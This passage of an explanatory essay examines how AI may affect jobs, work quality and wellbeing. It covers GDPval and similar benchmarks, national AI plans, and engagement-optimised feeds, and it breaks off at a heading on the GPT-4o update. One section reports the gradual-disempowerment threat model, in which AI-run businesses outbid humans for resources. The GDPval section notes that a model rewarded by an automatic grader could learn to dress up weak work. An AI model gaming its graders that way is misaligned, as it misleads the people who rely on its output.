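In the extreme scenario, a transfer worth about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' lost income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark says that such growth would give governments options that are "unimaginable today". Korinek and colleagues are less hopeful, noting that no government has ever made transfers on that scale in response to new technology and that American regions hurt by Chinese imports mostly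 went without compensation.

### How far the comparison with early industry holds

Workers in rich democracies who lose their jobs to AI have protections that the handloom weavers lacked. They can vote and join a union, the law limits their hours, and the state pays unemployment benefit and pensions. British workers gained most of these protections only after the worst decades of industrialisation. People in rich countries also have clean water, vaccines and hospitals, so losing income is less dangerous to their health than it was in Manchester in 1830.

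AI could also improve health directly, by speeding up the discovery of treatments. This could matter a great deal, since better health added more to British welfare between 1760 and 1850 than higher wages did. But the health gains may come later than the job losses. Korinek and colleagues estimate that even in the extreme scenario, AI would add well under 1% to the stock of useful ideas by 2030, because research still depends on slow physical work. More than one of Anthropic's reviewers thought this estimate was too low.

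Existing protections have gaps. In most American states, unemployment benefits last at most 26 weeks, or about six months. When Anthropic surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026, the median respondent expected someone displaced by AI to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation. Welfare systems are also national. If an American company's AI replaces a call-centre worker in Manila, the profits may be taxable in the United States, but the worker has no claim on American benefits.

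The speed of change is another reason to worry. If a trade declines over 40 years, older workers can retire and young people can choose other work, but if it declines in four, many people lose their livelihoods in mid-career. In the substantial scenario, workers' share of income falls by four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the United States in the four decades after 1980.

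The most important difference between AI and earlier technologies may be that AI can do new tasks as well as old ones. Railways needed clerks and mechanics because no machine could write letters or repair an engine. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that earlier technologies automated narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide which sums are worth doing. AI systems can increasingly do both. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make it even harder for them to compete.

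That argument is strong for office work and weaker for manual jobs and jobs in which customers want to deal with a person. A patient may not want a machine to bathe them even if it does the job well. So the history of industrialisation is a useful warning that a whole occupation can lose its income while output grows, but it doesn't show how many occupations AI will affect. Today's workers are better protected than the weavers were, but they face a technology that can do far more kinds of work.

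### Would governments still need their citizens?

Votes and welfare states protect people only while governments keep responding to the public. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken that responsiveness too, even if no AI system tries to seize power. People influence institutions openly, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, but also because governments and companies need their labour. Governments that wanted skilled workers built schools, and governments that needed large armies had reason to extend political rights. If AI did most of the work, governments would no longer have those reasons.

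Taxes are one example. A government that relies on taxing wages loses money when its citizens are ill, badly educated or out of work, but one that relies on taxing AI companies can neglect its citizens at little cost to its budget. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which get their money from oil or similar sources and tend to depend less on their citizens' support. Security is another example. Rulers have always had to consider that soldiers and police might refuse an order, but automated surveillance and weapons would make this less of a concern.

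These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby against rules that would slow the replacement, which helps them replace more workers and earn more. Consumers have less to spend, so businesses have less reason to make what people want.

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might be richer than they are today, through benefits or shares, but would have little say in how the economy or the state was run. GDP would look excellent and household incomes might too, so a government that tracked only those figures would miss the loss of autonomy. In the more severe outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until even necessities became unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent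 it.

The comparison with oil states only partly supports the argument. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because its democracy was well established before it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where a government gets its money. But Norway still needs most of its people to work, so its example doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if AI made most workers unnecessary.

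The AI researcher Tom Davidson gives the main reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. People who stop earning wages can still own capital, and AI systems could invest it for them. All the income AI systems generate goes to human owners unless the systems can own property themselves, in which case governments can tax what they earn. Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and states would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves, if their AI systems told them the truth. Because the process is gradual, people would also have time to understand it and respond. He guesses that, if developers make AI systems reliably do what people intend, the disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

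This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it is much less reassuring for most people. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital and that states would have less incentive to look after the rest. If a few thousand people owned the AI systems and everyone else lived on what those owners or the government chose to provide, output could be enormous while equality and autonomy collapsed. People who lived entirely on benefits or investments would also be more exposed to political change than workers are today, because workers who lose their savings can still earn a wage.

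Another objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In their account, every feedback loop makes matters worse, whereas in real societies people also organise against changes that hurt them, and governments change course. Jedlička suggests that the expectation of advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives.

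History supports Jedlička's claim that people will resist, but it gives less reason to hope they will succeed. The weavers petitioned and protested for decades and still lost their trade. Later movements won the vote and shorter hours, but at a time when employers needed workers and a strike could stop production. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why institutions respond to people, opposition is more likely to work while AI still can't replace most of the people who object.

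### What has happened to jobs so far

AI has had little visible effect on overall unemployment. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and one of the researchers behind the scenarios, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, points out that this is in sharp tension with repeated statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

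The signs of trouble are clearer for young workers. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) cites evidence that employment has grown more slowly among entry-level workers in the American occupations most exposed to AI. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, a large payroll company. Its first version found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline. The comparison accounted for problems that affected whole firms, but AI might not be the only reason firms hired fewer beginners in jobs such as programming.

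Results from Denmark are more reassuring. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no measurable effect on either, and the researchers ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time.

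The two findings can both be true. A company that stops hiring graduates can leave its existing staff and their pay untouched, so a study of people who already have jobs would miss the harm. Unemployment figures may miss some of it as well, because a graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed.

It is also too early to expect large effects. Korinek and colleagues report that 18% of American firms, which together employed 32% of workers, used AI in late 2025. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all work. The three scenarios in their model hardly differ before 2028, so low unemployment today is consistent with the extreme scenario as well as the modest one.

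### What AI does to the quality of work

People can keep their jobs and pay but still lose control over how they work. Acemoglu and Johnson warn that AI could bring back the close supervision of early factories, with employers directing and checking all kinds of workers minute by minute. They accept that monitoring can also make workplaces safer and help prevent harassment. But they cite evidence that employers already use technology to make people work harder, and even to encourage them to cut corners on safety.

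*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a recent survey of more than 8,000 employees in 27 European countries, suggests that any harm so far is small. Employees more exposed to AI systems, software that assigns work, and automated tracking had slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security. The researchers had expected AI to harm wellbeing by putting workers under strain, but their data did not support this. The association may not reflect an effect of AI, since employers may track people more closely in jobs that were already insecure. The measure also combines AI with tracking, so it can't show whether a helpful chatbot has the same effect as software that counts keystrokes.

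In *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (2025), Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella used a German household survey that follows the same people over time, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. They compared changes in wellbeing from 2000 to 2020 between occupations with more and less exposure to AI. If the two groups had similar trends before AI spread and different ones afterwards, AI would be a likely cause. They found no significant harm to life satisfaction, job satisfaction or mental health on average. Physical health seemed to improve slightly, especially among workers without a degree. In HCAMag's *AI's impact on employee wellbeing, according to science*, Stella suggests that this was because their jobs had become less physically demanding.

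That result is less firm than it sounds. A 2023 version of the research, listed on IZA's *Luca Stella* page, reported lower job and life satisfaction among exposed workers, though no harm to mental health. In the 2025 version, the researchers also found small negative effects on satisfaction when they used workers' own reports of their AI use instead of inferring it from their occupations, so the answer depends on how researchers decide who is exposed. The data also end two years before ChatGPT appeared, so they mostly concern older kinds of AI.

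*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Mental Health of Manufacturing Workers* uses a 2018 national survey in which Chinese factory workers who used AI had better mental health than those who didn't, apparently because their working environment was better. The benefit was greatest for low-skilled workers and those born before 1980. Workers who used AI also worked more overtime, but the researchers found no sign that this affected their mental health. The survey measured AI use only once, so it can't show whether AI improved factories or whether better factories were more likely to adopt AI.

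Evidence on today's chatbots is mixed as well. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained most. Their work also became more pleasant in one respect, since customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often.

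For *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye spent eight months studying an American technology company with about 200 employees, watching people work and interviewing more than 40 of them. The company offered AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. Employees worked faster, took on tasks that used to belong to colleagues, and let work spread into breaks and evenings, often without being asked. The study covered one company and had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the extra work AI caused or how common the pattern is. It does describe how the pattern can arise, with people starting more tasks because starting one takes only a short prompt.

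A randomised experiment found the opposite for working time. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Eleanor Dillon and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, studied 7,137 office workers, some of whom received an AI assistant by lottery. In the second half of the six-month trial, those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and did less work outside normal hours. The researchers found no change in the amount or type of work people did. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the study of the technology company. But only some people in each workplace had the assistant, so managers had little reason to raise targets for everyone.

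That difference may explain the conflicting results. If AI saves an employee two hours a week, the employee can go home earlier, do more of the work they enjoy, or take on more tasks. While the tool is new, employees may be able to choose. Once every colleague has it, a manager can assign more work to fill the two hours, and employees without bargaining power may find it hard to refuse. *Artificial intelligence in the workplace* (2025), a plan for a continually updated review of research on workers' safety, health and wellbeing, describes the need for evidence as urgent. The most useful studies would follow whole workplaces for several years after everyone has the tools, and record hours, workload and control over the working day as well as output.

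## What do AI companies and governments count as success?

AI companies mostly publish figures on their systems' performance, user numbers and revenue. Governments mostly set targets for computing power and adoption. Both also promise better lives, but they seldom quantify that promise.

### OpenAI's definition of general AI

The mission of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". The company's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

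This definition sets a threshold for what AI can do, and the promise about people is separate. AI that did most paid work better than people would still count as AGI even if a few owners received all the income.

The Charter doesn't specify whether "most" is measured in hours, wages or something else. Suppose a small economy pays for 100 hours of care work at $15 an hour and 50 hours of legal work at $100. A system that can do only the legal work covers a third of the hours but 77% of the wages. Neither measure includes a parent's unpaid childcare. Coyle calls economic value "a moral metric, not a technical one", but economists usually measure it by what somebody pays. A shorter definition in OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, "generally smarter than humans", has no economic test.

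OpenAI's leaders have since written about wellbeing more directly. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026) hopes for "widespread flourishing" and for people to be happier and more fulfilled, but offers no way to check whether this is happening. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) list three current goals: build an automated AI researcher, accelerate the economy while working to share the gains widely, and give everyone a personal AGI. They give a date only for the first goal, and think AI may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They cite a 23-year rise in the average lifespan when describing what electricity and related technologies did for people, but set no comparable measure for AI.

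### How GDPval works

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a test that comes close to the Charter's idea of economically valuable work. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages among those where at least 60% of the work is digital. Workers in these occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

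Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task typically takes an expert about seven hours and produces something like a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work wins or ties.

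This design leaves out manual work and tasks that depend on communication between people. Registered nurses are among the 44 occupations, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*, but GDPval can test only nursing tasks that produce a digital file, not how a nurse calms a frightened patient.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. By April 2026 the top score in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* was 84.9%.

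Later results are harder to compare with these. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the July launch announcement, the results table gives scores on GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It uses Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict how often one competitor will beat another:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the difference between their ratings. Human experts' work is set at about 1,000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748. The formula then gives the model a 98.7% chance of beating the expert. But in the first version of GDPval-AA an AI model did the judging, so this isn't the same as 98.7% of human experts preferring the AI's work.

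The result tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, include no GDPval score. OpenAI may have had good reasons to move to newer tests, but a reader who relies on its launch announcements can't follow one measure from 2025 to the end of 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the model and found that it scored six points higher than its predecessor on a general index of ability but about 45 Elo points lower on GDPval-AA, so the predecessor would win about 56% of comparisons between them. Claude Opus 5.5 now leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with a score of 1,866.

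### From a benchmark score to time saved

A model that produces good work quickly doesn't save an equal amount of human time, because somebody has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the average time for a task as

M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the model's time, R is the time an expert needs to review the result, w is the chance that it is good enough, and H is the time the expert would need to do the task alone. In their data H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, so it was 90 times as fast as the expert. But its work was good enough only 39% of the time, so the average task still took 4.5 + 109 + 246, or about 360 minutes. That is a saving of 11%. With GPT-4o, experts would have been slower than if they had worked alone.

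The same formula suggests how much has changed since then. If w rises to 85% and review takes as long as before, the average task takes about 174 minutes. Productivity more than doubles, but the expert spends 109 of those minutes checking a machine's work. Some people would welcome this change and others would miss the part of the job they enjoyed, but GDPval was not designed to measure these reactions.

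The estimate also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes. When other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of its failures catastrophic, meaning the work would have been harmful or dangerously wrong if used. That is fewer than 2 in 100 of all its attempts, but the harm from a single wrong diagnosis can outweigh the savings from many quick reports.

High scores on such tests don't guarantee that a model can replace an employee. In November 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra under the heading "A new standard for professional work" (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. The research organisation Epoch AI then tried both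 models and four others on tasks from its own work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. One likely reason for the gap between test scores and real work is that GDPval's instructions are unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what information it needed.

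### What a high score means for a customer and an employee

One GDPval task, according to TechRadar, is to email a reply to a dissatisfied customer. If an AI's replies matched or beat an experienced professional's 85% of the time, that would be useful evidence that the AI can read a complaint, follow instructions and write a suitable answer. A small company that can't afford a customer-service team might use it to give customers much better replies.

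But the graders compare two emails and don't learn whether the customer got the refund or the product was repaired. If the company's instructions were to keep refunds low, graders could prefer a reply that politely talks a customer out of money they are owed.

The score also doesn't show what happens to the employees. Each person on a team of 20 might answer 20 complaints a day and spend 20 minutes on each. With AI, each reply takes 8 minutes to check and send. The company could let everyone go home after 2 hours and 40 minutes on full pay. It could give each person 50 complaints a day, if there are enough complaints. Or it could dismiss 12 people and have the other 8 do all the work. The GDPval score and the number of replies per hour of work are the same in all three cases.

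Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, told TechCrunch that people can use AI to offload some of their work and "do potentially higher value things", BusinessGhana reports. This team might do the same, depending on what their employer wants from them. To find out, researchers would have to follow the team, as Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond did with customer-support agents, measuring both the agents' output and how customers treated them.

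### Usage, users and revenue

The Anthropic Economic Index, launched in February 2025, measures what people use AI for. Anthropic's software sorts conversations with Claude by topic and matches them to the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks, which GDPval also draws on. It also separates automation, in which Claude does a task with little human involvement, from augmentation, in which a person works with Claude or learns from it. In the first report, augmentation accounted for 57% of use and automation for 43%. By September 2025 automation was slightly ahead, and it made up 77% of use by businesses that had built Claude into their own software.

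The distinction between augmentation and automation is more informative than a count of users, but augmentation isn't always good for workers, and automation isn't always bad for them. If a lawyer revises drafts with Claude, that counts as augmentation even if the firm has stopped hiring junior lawyers. Handing all of a nurse's paperwork to Claude counts as automation, even when the nurse spends the saved time with patients. The index also covers only people who use Claude, so it misses anyone who lost work because other people use it.

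User numbers are a simpler measure. In October 2025 Altman said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. This figure is good evidence that many people find ChatGPT worth returning to, but it counts someone who asks for one recipe a week the same as someone who talks to ChatGPT for six hours a day. OpenAI has said that it doesn't judge ChatGPT by how much time people spend using it.

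Revenue shows that customers value a product enough to pay for it. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported that annualised revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and argued that it should grow with the value AI delivers. But the people affected by AI are often not the ones paying for it. If a company with 20 customer-service workers buys an AI system, the seller receives the same revenue whether the staff get shorter days or lose their jobs.

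Revenue can also affect which abilities developers test. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that it is a mistake to choose tasks by their share of GDP, as GDPval does. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, so their test covers areas such as chip design, finance and quantitative trading and leaves out government. The best model scores only 12%. The test is a sensible way to track the most advanced models, but it is a poor way to learn whether AI can help someone claim a disability benefit.

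Companies recognise some of these limits. In its GPT-5.6 announcement, OpenAI reported that its internal use of AI agents, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), had grown about 22-fold in six months. It added that adoption figures do not by themselves measure research progress. Nor do they by themselves measure improvements in people's lives. The announcement also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5% on a health test, HealthBench Professional, but that test grades the model's answers and can't show whether patients recover.

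### Published measures and training objectives

A company can advertise a benchmark without training its models on it. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) claims that most AI systems "optimize narrow proxies such as adoption, productivity, engagement". That fairly describes what many companies pursue, but the paper doesn't show that developers use these figures as training rewards. A company can measure adoption, for example, only after it releases a model, so adoption works better as a product measure than as a training reward.

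Developers disclose part of what they train for. OpenAI said that it gave GPT-6 Astra targeted training for professional settings and that the model learned to leave irrelevant context out of its documents. It also described training meant to keep models in line with what people intend. It did not publish the full set of rewards or how each is weighted, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them resembles GDPval or reflects the user's wellbeing.

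GDPval would be easy to train on because OpenAI released 220 tasks and an automatic grader. The grader agrees with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between two experts. A developer who used it as a reward would also reward output that the grader wrongly prefers. Presentation also affects the score. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points by changing some of its tools and improving its prompt, mostly with instructions to check its files and fix the formatting. This was a real improvement, since clients prefer readable slides, but a model could also learn to make weak analysis look professional.

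### National AI plans

Governments have less excuse than companies for a narrow view of success, since they are responsible for health, employment and taxation as well as industry. The main plans published in 2025 were the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan*, the "AI Plus" guidelines from China's State Council, and the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the British government. The EU column in the table also includes targets from the Digital Decade programme and rules from the AI Act.

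| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Global dominance in AI | Growth, better public services and a strong domestic AI industry | European leadership in AI | AI throughout the economy and society |
| Numerical targets | None for growth or adoption | At least 20 times as much public AI research computing by 2030 | At least triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years; 75% of firms using AI, cloud computing or big data by 2030 | Over 70% uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027, and over 90% by 2030 |
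| Health | Faster adoption in healthcare | More AI in the National Health Service | Online access to health records for everyone by 2030 | Better and more efficient local clinics |
| Work | Studies of job losses and wages | More AI specialists and training | Strict rules for AI that hires or manages workers | Assessments of the risk to jobs |
| Equality | No measure | More women in AI and investment in former industrial areas, without a target for either | A better balance of women and men among technology specialists | A narrower gap between countries, without a measure |

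All four governments mention health, but none of their plans sets a target for how healthy people should become. The EU comes closest, with a target for access to health records. The White House wrote of a new golden age of "human flourishing", but for healthcare it asked officials to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. A hospital could raise its productivity by processing patients faster, even if no more of them got well.

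The plans also focus more on the number of jobs than on their quality. The White House told existing statistical agencies to study job creation, displacement and wages, which would help to show early on if output growth and wellbeing diverge. China's State Council asked officials to steer innovation towards fields that create jobs. Neither set a target for working hours or for how much control people have over their work. The EU's rules may protect workers by banning certain uses of AI, but they don't measure whether work has improved.

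Adoption targets are particularly easy to meet without helping anyone. A firm that uses AI to draft a monthly newsletter counts towards the EU's 75% just as much as one that uses it to find faults in train brakes. Britain's computing target has a similar weakness, because it measures an input. The British government also publicised an estimate of the gains it hoped for, up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade, but that figure measures output too.

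| Measure | Who uses it | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | OpenAI and Artificial Analysis | How good AI's work is compared with a professional's | What happens to customers and employees |
| Cost per task | OpenAI and Artificial Analysis | The price of running the model | Time spent checking, and the cost of serious mistakes |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Anthropic | Which tasks people use Claude for, and how | Results, and people who don't use Claude |
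| Weekly users | AI companies | People who return to a product | Whether they are better off |
| Revenue | AI companies and investors | What customers pay | Effects on people who don't pay |
| Computing capacity | The UK and the EU | Equipment available to run AI | What people use it for |
| Adoption rate | The EU and China | Firms or people using AI | Whether the use is valuable |

### The case for counting output

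Output measures have important advantages. Two companies can run their models on the same tasks and compare the results, and a company that exaggerates risks being caught by an independent tester. A promise that AI will help people flourish can't be checked this way. Patwardhan and colleagues add that adoption and GDP growth can lag years behind an invention, whereas a test of ability gives early notice of possible effects. Such tests are also useful to critics of AI, since a government that worries about bookkeepers' jobs needs to know whether AI can keep books.

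These measures are less objective than they look. Two experts disagree about 29% of GDPval comparisons, and Kan and colleagues dispute which tasks belong in such a test. But people would disagree far more about whether AI had made a country's citizens flourish.

A company also can't reasonably be held responsible for a whole society's wellbeing. OpenAI doesn't set unemployment benefits or decide whether employers shorten the working day. Altman and Pachocki compare AI to cars, which became broadly beneficial only after societies added seatbelts, traffic laws and driving licences. A company that took charge of its users' wellbeing might also start deciding how they should live, which would threaten the autonomy it was meant to protect.

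The comparison with cars also shows the limits of this defence. People expect a carmaker to know how often its brakes fail and what happens to passengers in a crash, even if they don't expect it to answer for national life expectancy. An AI company could likewise ask its business customers whether complaints were resolved, whether staff hours changed and how much time went into checking the AI's work. OpenAI has invited a higher standard than most companies by saying in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Governments can't use this defence, and many already collect figures on health, pay and working hours that they could include in their AI plans.

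## What happens when AI is tuned to hold people's attention or win their approval?

Companies publish figures on how much people use their products, and also use records of people's behaviour to shape those products. A social media company uses these records to decide which posts to show, and a chatbot company can use them to decide how its model should reply. Social media companies have done this for longer, so researchers know more about its effects there.

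### From behaviour to ranking

A social media app logs what each person likes, replies to or lingers on. An AI model learns from these records to predict how the person will react to each new post, and the app ranks posts by a score that combines the predictions. In April 2023 Twitter, now X, predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether someone would reply to a tweet or spend at least two minutes on it, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). TikTok reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

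Suppose an app gives one point for a like and ten for a reply. Its model predicts that a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying, which gives a score of 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.3. For an insulting post about politics, the chances are 5% and 5%, so the score is 0.05 + 0.5, or 0.55. The app therefore ranks the insulting post above the photo, even if the user would reply only because the post made them angry.

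The company also runs A/B tests on changes to the ranking. It gives some users the old version and others the new one, then often keeps the version that people use more. This treats use as proof of value, but people also do things they would rather not do.

### A model of inconsistent preferences

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) consider a company that sincerely wants to make its users happy but can observe only their behaviour. They compare the company to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl.

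Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive side and a considered side. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user continues straight to the next one. If it doesn't, the considered side decides whether to stay. The considered side also decides whether to open the app. They treat the considered side's preferences as what the user really wants.

Suppose each item takes one minute. Let v be the average value of an item while the user still wants to be there, and W the value of spending that minute on something else. After each item, the considered side still wants more with probability q. The impulsive side wants the next item with probability p, which the researchers call moreishness. The average length of a visit, T, and its average value to the user, S, are then

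T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the user wants. The second covers the time after they have had enough, when they gain nothing and lose W every minute. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Version of the app | q | p | Minutes per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
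| Somewhat moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Making the app very hard to stop using lengthens the average visit from 5 minutes to 9 and cuts its value from 5 to 1. Making the content interesting for longer also lengthens the average visit to 9 minutes, but raises its value to 9. A company that measures only visit length can't tell these changes apart.

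As the company increases moreishness, visits lengthen to a maximum of 10 minutes, when p is about 0.83. At that point the user gets no more from the app than from doing something else. If p goes any higher, the user decides on reflection that the app isn't worth opening, and engagement drops to zero. This resembles a heavy user suddenly deleting their account.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose every increase of 0.1 in p also adds 0.08 to the value of an item. The user is then best off when p is 0.5, where visits last 6 minutes and are worth 6. But the company gets the longest visits, nearly 14 minutes, when p is about 0.9 and the value to the user is again zero.

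The model assumes people know how likely they are to get carried away. Those who underestimate it may keep opening an app that makes them worse off. A hedonist could object that the model overstates the harm, because it leaves out any pleasure the impulsive side gets from the extra minutes.

### What Twitter's ranking showed people

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order.

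The table shows, in standard deviations, how the tweets the algorithm chose differed from the most recent ones. A standard deviation measures how much answers usually vary.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political opponent's side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
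| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, which supports the defenders of engagement. But for political tweets, they preferred the ones they would have seen in date order. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, so for political content, longer use did not mean they were seeing more of what they wanted.

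An obvious remedy is to ask people what they want and rank by their answers. Milli and colleagues simulated this by reordering each person's roughly 20 tweets. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because the reordering removed tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A larger pool of tweets might have included more polite disagreement.

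The comparison with recent tweets helps separate the effect of the algorithm from people's choices about whom to follow. Participants reported how single tweets made them feel, which doesn't show whether the algorithm made their lives worse. They were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on people's general hostility towards the other party over periods of up to three months.

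### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Researchers can test whether people would be better off without a product by paying some of them to stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) did this with Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. People who left Facebook spent less time online and more time with family and friends, though they also watched more television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher wellbeing. Many continued to use Facebook less after the experiment ended.

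A much larger study by Allcott, Stroud, Tucker and colleagues (2025) involved about 35,000 people before the 2020 presidential election. Some left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, while the control group left for only the first week. The researchers combined answers about happiness, depression and anxiety into one index. It improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who left Facebook for the full six weeks and by 0.041 among those who left Instagram, compared with the controls.

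These effects are small. If emotional state follows a bell curve, an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. According to Business Today (2026), the researchers compared the effect to about 3.8% more people saying they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, notes that the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of effects they tested. An exploratory analysis suggested larger benefits for Facebook users over 35 and for women under 25 on Instagram.

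Because the control group also left for a week, the study compares a long break with a short one. It may understate the effect of leaving if one week already does some good. It also cannot show what would happen if a whole group of friends left together and made plans another way.

Participants in the 2018 experiment also needed an average of $180 to give up Facebook for a month, the American Economic Association reports, and after a month away they wanted only $14 to $18 less. So they still valued Facebook highly, even though they felt slightly better without it. They may have valued things that a mood survey doesn't measure, such as news and contact with distant friends, or overestimated what they would lose. The researchers concluded that Facebook still provides large benefits, but that the usual methods may overstate them.

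### The GPT-4o update

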